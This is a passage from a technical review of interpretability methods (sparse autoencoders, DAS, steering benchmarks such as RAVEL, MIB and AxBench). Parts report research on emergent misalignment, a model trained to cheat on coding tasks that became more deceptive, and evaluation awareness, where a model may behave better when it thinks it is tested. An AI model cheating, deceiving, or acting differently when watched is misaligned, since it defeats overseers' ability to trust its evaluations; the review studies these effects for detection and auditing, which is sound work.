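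Marks and colleagues tested the circuits on subject–verb agreement in four kinds of sentence. In "The athlete that the managers like", for instance, the next verb has to agree with "athlete". They set everything outside a circuit to its average value and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained, on a scale where the whole model scores 1 and a model with everything averaged scores 0. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the behaviour, whereas about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. This comparison is biased in the SAEs' favour, because an error node is a whole vector and can carry far more information than a neuron. Marks and colleagues acknowledge this, and they found that removing the residual stream's error nodes severely disrupted the model.

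In a second, more convincing test, ablating a few nodes from a circuit destroyed the model's performance on the task, even with every error node left in place. The same damage required ablating hundreds of neurons. The model therefore depends on a small number of latents for these sentences.

The circuit for sentences with a relative clause is also easy to follow. Some latents detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs in general. Others detect the clause boundary and help move the subject's number to the end of the clause, where the verb comes. But Marks and colleagues used a high threshold to get a graph small enough to label by hand. The resulting graph has 86 nodes and a score of 0.21, so it covers only about a fifth of the behaviour.

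Marks and colleagues also applied the method to behaviours they had not chosen. An algorithm grouped texts in which Pythia seemed to predict the next token for similar reasons, and they used the gradient estimates to find a circuit for each of thousands of groups. In one group, the model continued sequences such as "A3 … A" with "4". The circuit combined latents that detect the repeated pattern and carry over the 3 with latents for moving on to the next number. This apparently single skill therefore had at least two parts, although how to evaluate such circuits remains an open problem in the researchers' view.

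### Removing a bias from a classifier

The same paper gives one of the better demonstrations that editing latents can be useful. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on Pythia's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could use gender or profession equally well. On a test set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, its answers matched the person's gender much more often than their profession.

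Their fix, SHIFT, starts by computing a circuit for the classifier from the biased training data. The circuit contained 67 latents. For each one, the researchers looked at the texts that activated it most and the tokens whose probabilities changed most when they ablated it. They judged 55 latents irrelevant to profession, such as ones that promoted female-associated words in biographies of women, and set all 55 to zero.

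| Classifier | Matches profession (%) | Matches gender (%) | Profession accuracy in the worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 latents removed by human judgement | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| Same, then retrained on the biased data | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 latents removed with the help of balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons removed with the help of balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
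| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The worst group is whichever of the four combinations of gender and profession the classifier performs worst on. After retraining, the edited classifier did almost as well as one trained on balanced data, although none of its labels separated profession from gender. Choosing latents by human judgement also worked at least as well as choosing them by their measured effect on gender predictions, which requires the balanced labels. Using neurons instead of latents worked less well even with those labels, and Marks and colleagues couldn't choose neurons by human judgement because almost none were interpretable.

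The result is evidence of specificity as well as necessity, since accuracy at predicting gender fell almost to the 50% chance level while accuracy at predicting profession improved. The main limitation is that the researchers had planted the bias themselves. SHIFT is supposed to help with biases that nobody has anticipated, and people who already expect a gender signal are more likely to recognise it in a list of 67 latents. The experiment also used a small model and a two-way classification task.

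### Latents that track a concept without producing it

Raising a latent that is active on adjectives may not make a model produce adjectives. Menon and colleagues tested this on their artificial grammars, where they knew the rules behind the data. Their transformers had two layers and produced valid strings over 99% of the time, and the SAEs decomposed the output of the first layer.

One grammar consists of arithmetic expressions in which the operator comes before its arguments. To write a valid string, the model must track how many more expressions are needed. One SAE latent was active exactly when one more was needed. If the model used this latent to determine when to stop, forcing it on should make the model finish after one more expression, and forcing it off should keep the model from finishing on time. Menon and colleagues gave the model unfinished strings and clamped the latent to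 zero, to its largest observed value, and to the negative of that value. In the four cases they list, the strings needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions, and the model produced exactly that many under every clamp.

The adjective latent gave the same kind of result in a simplified English grammar. Clamping it to evenly spaced values across its range, on every token during free generation, barely changed the shares of nouns, verbs, adjectives and other parts of speech, or the share of grammatical sentences.

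Menon and colleagues reasonably conclude that these latents only correlate with the concept, but the experiment can't rule out redundancy. The counting latent marks only one value of the counter, so other directions must carry the rest. Those directions may have kept supplying the correct count after the edit. Either way, someone relying on the latent's label would have predicted the wrong result. Menon and colleagues suggest adding a term to the SAE's training loss that rewards causal effects. The added term often produced latents that changed the output, though only in these small grammars, and they call it a proof of concept.

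In larger models, a latent often has an effect other than the one its label suggests. Arad and colleagues measured this with two scores. Both start from the 20 tokens that a latent's decoder vector promotes most under the logit lens, which multiplies the vector directly by the model's output matrix.

- The input score looks at texts that strongly activate the latent and takes the most active token in each. It is the share of these tokens that are also in the list of 20.
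- The output score measures whether amplifying the latent makes the model produce a token from the list. On the neutral prompt "In my experience,", Arad and colleagues add ten times the value of the most active latent to the one they are testing. They then find the highest-ranked token from the list and compute (1 − rank/vocabulary size) × probability. The score is the rise in this quantity.

For a token ranked near the top, the first factor is almost 1, so the output score is roughly the increase in that token's probability.

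They computed both scores for 100 random latents in each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of the layers, input scores were high and output scores were close to zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in the layers between. Few latents scored high on both.

A latent from layer 8 of the 2B model has a very low output score, 0.000005. It is active on the word "primary", and its top tokens are all forms of "primary", which gives it an input score of 0.82. But when Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly, the model wrote "school" repeatedly. A latent from layer 22 has "hair" and its variants as top tokens, with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it moderately produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair, and amplifying it too much produced "hair" repeatedly.

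The "primary" latent clearly affects the model's output, apparently because later layers treated the current word as "primary" and predicted what usually comes next. The same thing happened with a latent for "contact", which made the model write about lenses. So a low output score is evidence only that amplifying a latent doesn't produce the words its direction points to. The latent may still affect the output in other ways. This distinction is useful for steering, because people who steer a model usually want the concept itself rather than whatever tends to follow it.

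Steering worked better with latents chosen by output score. Arad and colleagues counted how many tokens from a latent's list appeared in each steered text of up to 20 tokens. The average rose from 0.5–0.6 with all latents to 1.1–1.4 with only those scoring at least 0.9. Removing the same number of latents at random made no real difference. Within the later layers alone, the average rose from about 0.8 to the same 1.1–1.4 range, so the improvement didn't come only from preferring late layers.

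This evidence is partly circular, because the output score and the success measure both count tokens from the same list after the same kind of edit. The score may also overlook latents for abstract concepts such as politeness, which have no obvious list of 20 tokens. The filter also improved results on *AxBench*, which provides more independent evidence because a language model judges the steered text. But Jørgensen and Hansen found that dropping the output score from their selection procedure made only a modest difference. They were surprised that they had already found latents with the right effect by using human tags as labels.

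Other ways of choosing latents have since done better than the output score on the same benchmark. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) ranked latents by how much they change the model's confidence in its next token, which beat the output score on all three models tested. *From Input to Output* (2026) also beat the output score, by combining a description of what activates a latent with one of its effect on the output.

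Scores that involve no intervention look much less reliable. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) picked the ten active latents with the largest scores on each task and then steered with them in small steps. The median score was more than a hundred times the measured effect. One cause is that rarely active latents can get very large scores. Researchers can still use such scores to shortlist latents, but shouldn't read them as effect sizes.

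### What laboratories have done with latents

Interest in editing latents grew in 2024, when researchers at Anthropic amplified a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge and their model kept bringing up the bridge. That year, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic also tried to change a model's social biases by steering with latents. Arad and colleagues cite this work as a warning that the texts that activate a latent don't reliably indicate how it affects the output.

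In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used latents to investigate emergent misalignment. Earlier research had found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also starts to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. The OpenAI team reproduced this in GPT-4o with insecure code and with bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They measured misalignment on 44 prompts, including one that asks what the model would do as ruler of the world, and counted an answer as misaligned only if it was malicious or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

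To find the cause, they trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer and ran it on the model before and after fine-tuning. They then narrowed down the latents in stages:

1. They ranked the latents by how much their average activity on the 44 prompts rose after fine-tuning, and kept the top 1,000.
2. They added each latent's decoder vector to every token's activation in the original GPT-4o, first at a fixed strength.
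3. For the most promising latents, they adjusted the strength so that at most 10% of the answers were incoherent, and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment.

For all ten latents, adding the latent's vector made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The strongest was latent 10, which is most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters and on jailbreak prompts that ask the model to play a persona. Adding its vector made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. Wang and colleagues call latent 10 the "toxic persona" latent.

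Several of the other nine respond to sarcasm, and two are labelled "first person narrative" and "misc. fiction/narration". Selecting latents by their effect found these two, which nobody searching the labels for signs of misalignment would have picked. The latents also caused different kinds of bad behaviour. Latent 10 increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while one of the sarcasm latents did increase factual errors.

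Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned many personas in its original training, some of them malicious. In their account, fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the malicious personas because they make bad advice more likely, and this also makes their other behaviour more likely. The steering results fit this explanation but don't establish it. As with the RePS suppression results, subtracting a strong enough vector could suppress misalignment even if fine-tuning had caused it in some other way. A more direct test would be to set the latent in the fine-tuned model to its value in the original model and measure how much misalignment remains. If most of it disappeared, that would be good evidence that fine-tuning acts through the latent.

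The latent was also useful for detection. Its average activity separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the study. It rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. Latent 10 was more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored 0% on the misalignment prompts but had become more deceptive.

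Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a fairly easy case. They already knew what the bad behaviour was, a grader could recognise it, and the fine-tuning was short, so the SAE still fitted the fine-tuned model. When they ranked latents by their activity on the fine-tuning data alone, without the 44 prompts, latent 10 and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100. But the steering stage needs prompts that bring out the behaviour, and it isn't clear how to run that stage for a problem that nobody has noticed yet. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) applies the two-way steering test to fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, with the same 10% limit on incoherent answers. These are open models, so outside researchers can inspect and edit the latents.

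Laboratories now also use these tools when they assess a model for release. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) lists SAE latents, attribution graphs and activation oracles among the practical tools of its alignment assessment. One intervention in the assessment targeted evaluation awareness, meaning the model's representation of whether it is being tested. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the finding that inhibiting these representations modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful system prompts and with misuse, and had little effect on other evaluations. The quoted result refers to "representations" in general, and an ordinary steering vector could make the same kind of edit, so the result isn't evidence for or against SAEs in particular.

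The result is hard to interpret because it has two possible explanations, a problem that also applies to experiments on latents. Perhaps the model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested, and so may cooperate with misuse more often in real use than the evaluations suggest. Or perhaps the model recognises misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test, and the edit weakened that ability. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by repeating the edit on harmful requests that don't look like tests. If the model became more cooperative there too, the edit would have damaged its recognition of misuse and not just its awareness of being evaluated.

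## Comparing the methods at locating known variables

DAS exchanges, clamped latents and trained edits are each evaluated with a different measure of success, so their published scores can't be used to rank the methods. A benchmark makes the methods comparable by specifying in advance a variable that the model may represent, such as the continent a city is in. Each method has to find the part of an activation that carries this variable, and its score is how often exchanging that part between two prompts has the predicted effect on the output.

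### One test for unlike methods

Huang and colleagues, and later Mueller and colleagues, divide the search into three steps. A featurizer F re-expresses an activation in new coordinates. A selection g marks the coordinates that should carry the variable, with a 1 for each of these and a 0 for the rest. An interchange intervention then takes the marked coordinates from the source activation s and the others from the base activation b, and the inverse of F turns the result back into an activation:

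F⁻¹((1 − g) ∘ F(b) + g ∘ F(s))

The methods differ only in what they use for F and g:

| Method | New coordinates | What the researcher learns from labelled pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | None | Nothing, since every coordinate moves |
| Masked neurons | None | Which coordinates to exchange |
| Masked principal components | The directions along which activations vary most | Which components to exchange |
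| Masked SAE latents | The SAE's code | Which latents to exchange |
| DAS | A rotation | The directions themselves |

"Neuron" has a loose meaning here. It covers any single coordinate of an activation, including those of the residual stream.

For SAEs, Mueller and colleagues add the base's reconstruction error back after the exchange. Even if g selects every latent, the edited activation is the source's reconstruction plus the base's error, so the part of the activation that the SAE doesn't reconstruct keeps its base value.

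### Learning which coordinates to exchange

An activation has thousands of coordinates, and an SAE can have tens of thousands of latents, so nobody can try every subset. Differential binary masking (DBM) learns the selection by gradient descent. Each coordinate gets a trainable number mᵢ, and during training

gᵢ = sigmoid(mᵢ/T)

so the edit blends base and source instead of choosing between them. The temperature T falls as training goes on, which pushes each gᵢ towards 0 or 1. For mᵢ = 0.5, gᵢ is 0.51 at T = 10, 0.62 at T = 1 and 0.99 at T = 0.1. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, lowered T over this range. The loss is the same as for DAS. Some versions also penalise the size of the mask. Boundless DAS uses a similar trick, but it learns a rotation at the same time, whereas DBM has to take the coordinates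 as it finds them.

This restriction matters when a variable lies at an angle to the neuron axes. Suppose a two-dimensional model stores the continent along (0.6, 0.8) and the language along (0.8, −0.6), and the source has the same language as the base but a continent value higher by 1. The two activations then differ by (0.6, 0.8). Exchanging only the first neuron moves the base by (0.6, 0), which raises the continent by 0.36 but also shifts the language by 0.48. Exchanging only the second raises the continent by 0.64 and shifts the language by −0.48. Exchanging both works for this pair, but with a source in a different language it would change the language too. DAS can learn the direction (0.6, 0.8). A mask over SAE latents can select it only if the SAE has a latent there, and the benchmarks test whether it does.

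### Changing a city's country and nothing else

RAVEL covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Its 3,552 cities have six attributes each: country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone. A method that isolates the country should be able to change it without changing the other five. Huang and colleagues mostly use facts that the model gets right without any intervention. They test each method separately on entities and on prompts that it hasn't seen in training.

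DAS in its original form learns only from pairs in which the output should change, so nothing discourages it from picking a subspace that moves the language along with the country. Huang and colleagues therefore added a second term to the loss, which rewards the model for keeping its answer when the prompt asks about one of the other attributes. They call the result multi-task DAS, and they extended DBM in the same way. Their scores for Llama 2 7B average Cause and Iso over all attributes and take the best layer:

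| Method | Unseen entities | Unseen prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE latents | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Subspace from a linear probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Masked neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Masked neurons, multi-task | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

An edit with no effect would score about 50, so the SAE latents did no better than no edit, and masked neurons did only slightly better. But the 2024 result is weak evidence about SAEs, because the SAE had two disadvantages that later tests removed. Huang and colleagues chose its latents with a classifier that predicted the attribute, instead of a mask trained on interventions. They also left the reconstruction error out of the edited activation.

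RAVEL also reports findings about the language model itself. No supervised method could separate country from language, or latitude from longitude, even though the methods had different training objectives. Language and continent could be separated. Separation improved with depth. For the country subspace that multi-task DAS found, Iso rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16. The subspaces that worked had about 4% of the activation's dimensions.

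RAVEL's scoring assumes that a method should be able to change a city's country without changing its continent. But a city's country determines its continent, so a model could reasonably work out the continent from the country. In such a model, correctly changing the country of Paris to Japan would also move the city to Asia, and RAVEL would count that as a failure of the method. Huang and colleagues allow for attributes that no method can separate, but we can't tell from a low Iso score whether the method found too large a subspace or found the right one in a model where one attribute depends on the other.

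### Tests on GPT-2 small

Chaudhary and Geiger ran a test more favorable to SAEs. They selected latents with DBM, used only 40 cities whose names are single tokens, and tested only two attributes, country and continent. They compared four public SAEs for GPT-2 small: a TopK SAE from OpenAI, a ReLU SAE by Joseph Bloom, and two from Apollo that were also trained on how the reconstruction changes the model's output. The scores below are for changing the country while keeping the continent, and the results for the reverse are similar.

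| Features | Score at layer 1 | Score at layer 5 | Countries the model still knows after reconstruction at layer 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94 | 94 | 100 |
| Neurons | 71 | 73 | 100 |
| OpenAI SAE | 73 | 70 | 95 |
| Bloom SAE | 43 | 64 | 56 |
| Apollo SAE, output loss | 54 | 44 | 67 |
| Apollo SAE, output and later-layer loss | 59 | 44 | 1 |

The DAS scores show that separate subspaces for country and continent exist, so an SAE whose latents spanned them could have done equally well. Only the OpenAI SAE did as well as neurons. It also did the least damage to the model's knowledge, and some of the others probably scored lower because of poor reconstruction, not because they mixed up the two concepts. I would give the last row little weight because its results are hard to reconcile. With the SAE's reconstructions, the model got only 1% of the countries right, yet exchanging the SAE's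 latents supposedly changed the country correctly 86% of the time.

The score of 71 for neurons also overstates how well the mask separated country from continent, which it hardly did. To change the country, the mask exchanged 89% of the coordinates. The country then changed in 96% of cases, but the continent stayed the same in only 46%. To change the continent, it exchanged 12% of the coordinates, which left the country unchanged in 97% of cases but changed the continent in only 48%. Exchanging nearly all or nearly none of the coordinates could still pass about half of the remaining tests, partly because two cities on the same continent pass the continent test either way. The OpenAI SAE had almost the same results as this baseline at layer 1, where its attempts to change the country succeeded in 95% of cases and left the continent unchanged in 51%.

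Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, compared SAEs on the same model with a dictionary that they built from labels. Their task was indirect object identification, in which the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Three attributes describe each prompt: the indirect object, the subject, and which name comes first. For every value of every attribute, they averaged the activations over the prompts with that value and subtracted the overall average h̄. An activation is then roughly

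h ≈ h̄ + u(object: Mary) + u(subject: John) + u(order: object first)

Changing the indirect object from Mary to Anna involves subtracting the Mary vector and adding the Anna vector. This applies difference in means to every name at once. Makelov and colleagues judged each edit by whether the model predicted the same word as it did when they replaced the whole activation with one from a prompt that had the new value. With their supervised edits, the predictions matched in over 80% of cases at every stage of the computation they tested. The result is less informative for the subject, because the model often predicted the same word without any edit.

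For the SAEs, an algorithm chose a few latents to remove and a few to add to bring the activation as close as possible to the target. It could choose different latents for each prompt, which is more lenient than a mask. SAEs that Makelov and colleagues had trained on this task alone could change the order of the names with two to six latents, and could change the indirect object slightly. SAEs trained on general web text often needed 32 latents or more, and the edits discarded nearly the whole reconstruction. These SAEs did about as well as task-specific SAEs whose decoder vectors were left at their random starting values. This is a poor result, but Makelov and colleagues hadn't tuned their SAEs much, and the algorithm was designed to get close to the target activation, not to produce the right output.

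Makelov and colleagues also found one reason an SAE can miss a variable that matters. In one attention head, the activations carry the names of both the subject and the indirect object, and removing either name affects the output by a similar amount. SAEs with a wide range of sizes and penalties all found latents for many indirect objects but few subjects. The supervised vectors for indirect objects were slightly longer than those for subjects. When the researchers subtracted part of the indirect object vectors from the activations and trained new SAEs, more subject latents appeared. They call this effect occlusion. Reconstructing larger components reduces an SAE's loss more, so a small difference in length can determine which variable gets latents, even if the model uses both.

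### MIB's results on five tasks

The causal variable track of MIB, the 2025 benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, covers more models and variables. The tasks are multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object (MCQA), school science questions in the same format (ARC), two-digit addition, the part of RAVEL about cities, and indirect object identification. The models are Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 0.5B and GPT-2 small, though not every model is tested on every task. The SAEs come from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope.

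Each entry below is the average interchange intervention accuracy over all layers, followed by the best layer in brackets. The carry results are for Llama 3.1 8B and the others for Gemma 2 2B.

| Method | RAVEL: continent | RAVEL: country | MCQA: position of the answer | MCQA: letter of the answer | Addition: carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 (85) | 57 (67) | 77 (93) | 95 (97) | 54 (65) |
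| Masked neurons | 66 (71) | 53 (65) | 63 (84) | 84 (99) | 47 (58) |
| Masked principal components | 63 (70) | 47 (53) | 52 (81) | 57 (96) | 37 (56) |
| Masked SAE latents | 64 (72) | 49 (56) | 51 (65) | 73 (90) | 38 (55) |
| Whole vector | 48 (62) | 49 (57) | 44 (77) | 61 (100) | 35 (45) |

Both numbers are needed because the average includes layers where the variable may not be present, and the best layer's score can be high for a trivial reason. For example, exchanging the whole vector scores 100 on the answer's letter because the vector at the last token of the last layer determines the output. On RAVEL, the answer should change for half of the pairs and stay the same for the other half, so an edit that did nothing would again score about 50. Only DAS and masked neurons improved on that score for the country at a typical layer, and only slightly.

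SAE latents were about as good as neurons at locating the continent variable and worse for the other variables in the table. On RAVEL, SAE latents beat principal components on average for every attribute in both models, by one to three points, so Mueller and colleagues are slightly unfair to describe them as the worst option apart from the whole vector.

On MCQA, SAE masks never scored above 65 for the answer's position, even though a mask that selected every latent would come close to exchanging the whole vector, which scored 77 at its best layer. Either training failed to find such a mask, or some of the information about position is in the reconstruction error, which exchanging latents doesn't transfer. MCQA has only about 100 training prompts, so bad training is plausible. But on ARC, which has thousands of training pairs, SAE latents (70) also scored lower than the whole vector (74)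 and neurons (80). I suspect the reconstruction error is at least part of the explanation.

Mueller and colleagues didn't test SAEs on indirect object identification. They scored the other methods by how far the model's preference between the two names was from the predicted preference. DAS and masked neurons were almost tied on the subject's position, with errors of 2.20 and 2.22. DAS did better on the subject's identity, with an error of 2.08 against 2.35 for masked neurons.

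### The missing carry

No method found the carry variable in Gemma 2 2B, where every score was at chance. Scores were higher in Llama 3.1 8B, possibly because it reads a two-digit number as one token, while Gemma splits it into separate digits. Even Llama's best score, 65, is probably not evidence of a carry variable.

Half of the test pairs differ in the carry but not in the sum of the tens digits. For example, the base is 17+75 = 92 and the source is 11+71 = 82. Replacing the base's carry with the source's should give 82, which is also the source's answer, so a subspace that stores the answer's tens digit passes the test without storing a carry. DAS did well on such pairs in the middle layers, at the last token of the prompt, but failed completely on randomly chosen pairs. With a base of 17+25 and a source of 30+47, for instance, replacing the carry gives 32 and replacing the tens digit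 gives 72, so only a subspace for the carry can pass.

Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a form that no linear subspace captures. The scores are consistent with both explanations, and the low scores for the country variable in RAVEL are ambiguous in the same way.

### Why DAS leads, and what neurons add to the comparison

We should expect DAS to score higher than an SAE on this benchmark, because DAS learns its directions by training on the same kind of exchange that the benchmark scores. An SAE trains on general text without labels for the variable, and the labelled pairs can only help to choose among the latents it has already learned.

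Any selection of k neurons spans a subspace of rank k, so DAS with a high enough rank could in principle reproduce whatever a neuron mask does. When a mask scores higher than DAS, as with the carry in Gemma (43 against 35 at the best layer), the cause has to be DAS's training or its fixed rank, which was 16 for that variable. This argument doesn't quite extend to SAEs, because their encoders are nonlinear, but it does mean that we should read DAS as an estimate of what is possible rather than as a competing method. Chaudhary and Geiger call it a "skyline". If DAS scores high on a variable, another method's low score can't be explained by the model having no separate place for that variable.

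Comparing SAE latents with neurons is much fairer than comparing them with DAS. Both sets of coordinates are fixed before a variable is chosen, and DBM selects from both using the same labels. Neurons need no extra training, and in the residual stream they are close to an arbitrary choice of axes. If SAE latents were the units in which a model stores concepts, a mask over them should easily outperform a mask over neurons. MIB's finding that it doesn't is therefore stronger evidence against SAEs than the gap between SAEs and DAS.

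A mask uses one fixed set of latents for a variable, but an SAE may represent "continent" with separate latents for Europe, Asia and many narrower groups, and the mask has to find all of them. Most latents are inactive on any given pair, so they rarely receive a training signal. Absorption also leaves gaps in what the general latents cover. A dictionary that is good for reading single concepts might therefore do badly on this task. These are still real disadvantages for anyone who wants to change a variable reliably.

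### Gains from nonlinear training

In 2025 the BlackboxNLP workshop invited outside teams to submit methods to MIB. Only one team, Hirlimann and colleagues, entered the causal variable track (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). The team submitted two extensions of DAS. One passes the features through a small network with nonlinear functions, and the other applies only tanh, which squeezes each value to between −1 and 1.

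On RAVEL with Llama 3.1 8B, the simpler version raised the average from 75 to 84 for continent, from 58 to 70 for country and from 63 to 72 for language. At its best layers, it scored 89, 79 and 79. The version with the extra network scored within a point of these results. On MCQA, that version did slightly better than DAS, averaging 81 instead of 77 for the answer's position in Llama. None of the versions improved the results for the carry, where the tanh version averaged 53 and scored 65 at its best layer. The team submitted no results for Gemma.

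Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough featurizer can find variables the model doesn't have, and they ask for more controls. But they also say that the extra network operates only during training. If the final exchange is an ordinary linear one, their concern is weaker, and the gain would mean that the original DAS runs missed existing subspaces. This is plausible because Mueller and colleagues hadn't searched thoroughly for good training settings. The country variable in Llama would then be easier to isolate than the DAS score of 58 suggested.

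### Circuits made of neurons

The neuron baseline may itself have been too weak. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reused the subject–verb agreement sentences on which *Sparse Feature Circuits* had found that circuits needed far fewer SAE latents than neurons. An MLP layer expands its input into a longer vector, applies a nonlinear function to each entry separately, and projects the result back down to the size of the residual stream. Earlier comparisons had taken the neurons after this projection. Arora and colleagues took them before it, where the nonlinear function distinguishes the individual coordinates from other possible choices of axes. In Llama 3.1 8B, this change made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

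SAE latents still had a small advantage, which disappeared when they changed how they estimated each neuron's effect. Their method, RelP, computes one gradient instead of averaging several, and treats the attention weights, the normalisation factors and part of each activation function as constants. This simplification is used only to choose the neurons. To test the circuit, they ran the original model with everything outside the circuit set to its average. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb, and setting those neurons to their averages instead removed nearly all of it.

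This result weakens much of the case for SAEs that was based on small circuits, and neurons, unlike SAEs, leave no reconstruction error. But agreement circuits show how few units a behaviour needs, not whether a particular unit stores a particular variable. A neuron in a small circuit can still be polysemantic, and SHIFT, which removed a gender bias from a classifier, needs units that people can interpret. Arora and colleagues come closer to testing whether neurons store variables, using prompts that ask for the capital of the state containing a given city. They found small sets of neurons for intermediate steps, such as going from the city to its state, and could change the model's answer by steering them.

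### Variables that nobody proposed

All of these benchmarks start with a variable that someone has already thought of. This suits DAS, which can't run without one, but the main reason for training an SAE is to find variables that nobody has specified, and the benchmarks don't test that. An SAE's score on a benchmark like MIB wouldn't have reflected the latents about fiction and narration that turned up in OpenAI's study of emergent misalignment, because nobody would have listed them as variables to test. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that their test may overlook useful dictionaries that divide up the task differently from the way people do.

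The fixed list of variables also hides partial discoveries. An accuracy of 57 for the country could mean that an exchange works a little better than chance on every city, or reliably on some cities and not at all on others. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues) groups inputs using a procedure that could distinguish these cases. Applied to RAVEL, it might show which cities the method works on, and perhaps suggest a better variable than "country". This is a modest form of discovery, and it still needs an initial hypothesis to correct.

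Mueller and colleagues also exclude prompts that the model gets wrong, which removes about a third of the RAVEL prompts for Llama and 30% for Gemma. An auditor often cares most about these mistakes. The baselines cover only one layer and one token position at a time, so they would miss a variable spread over several tokens.

A direct test of discovery would require a model whose variables are known to the testers but not to the people looking for them. For a different part of MIB, Mueller and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer to perform indirect object identification through a circuit they had specified, and used it to check whether other methods recover the right connections. Testers could give SAEs trained on such a model to researchers who don't know the task, and count how many of the model's variables the researchers can name and then change.

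## Comparing the methods at steering text

In benchmarks such as RAVEL and MIB, each edit has one right answer. In steering, many different responses can answer a question and include a chosen concept, so AxBench, the 2025 benchmark that introduced ReFT-r1, uses a language model to judge them. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did badly on AxBench, and researchers still disagree about whether this was because of the SAEs themselves or how the benchmark used them.

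### How AxBench scores an answer

Wu and colleagues tested the methods at layers 10 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B. For each layer, they sampled 500 concepts, such as "References to rental services and associated equipment", from the automatic labels of Gemma Scope latents. ReFT-r1 and the other supervised methods had the same 144 training examples per concept.

To score a steering method on a concept, Wu and colleagues generated answers of up to 128 tokens to ten ordinary instructions at 14 steering strengths. They used five instructions to choose the best strength for that concept and the other five to measure the score. They skipped the selection step for prompting and fine-tuning, which have no strength to choose.

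GPT-4o-mini then rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept (c), the instruction (i) and fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

which is 0 if any rating is 0. Two answers that Jørgensen and Hansen collected with the same scoring show the effect. They steered Gemma 2 9B towards alcohol and asked how to say "good evening" in French. The model answered "Bonsoir" and added a reminder to drink responsibly. The ratings were 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so the score was 3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. When they steered the model towards China and asked what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, it recommended the sights of Beijing. The ratings were 2, 0 and 1. Their ordinary average is 1, but the harmonic mean is 0.

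This is a sensible choice, because steering strongly enough can often introduce a concept at the expense of everything else. But it also means that a benchmark average can include many zeros. An average of 0.9 could mean that 60% of the answers scored 1.5 and the rest scored zero.

### The 2025 results

The table gives averages over the four sites. The win rate is the share of concepts on which a method scored higher than the SAE, with ties counting as half. AUROC measures detection, which AxBench tests separately.

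| Method | Steering score | Win rate against the SAE (%) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 94.5 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 89.0 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 82.5 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 81.8 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 58.7 | 0.942 |
| SAE, latent with the matching label | 0.165 | 50.0 | 0.695 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled data | 0.157 | 48.8 | 0.917 |
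| Linear probe | 0.098 | 43.0 | 0.940 |

Prompting was easily the best method, and its lead was larger on the larger model. It scored about 0.7 on Gemma 2 2B and over 1.07 on Gemma 2 9B, where ReFT-r1 reached at most 0.63. GPT-4o-mini wrote a fairly elaborate prompt for each concept, instructing the model to mention the concept even where it seemed out of place.

GPT-4o-mini both wrote the positive training examples and judged the answers. The supervised methods could therefore learn what GPT-4o-mini classifies as an instance of a concept, while the SAE was trained without those examples. This probably gave the supervised methods some advantage, though it is hard to say how much.

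Difference in means had a different handicap, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma wrote the negative ones. Subtracting one set's average activation from the other's therefore also captures the difference between the two models' writing styles. That part of the vector would be much the same for all 500 concepts and would not help steer text toward any particular one.

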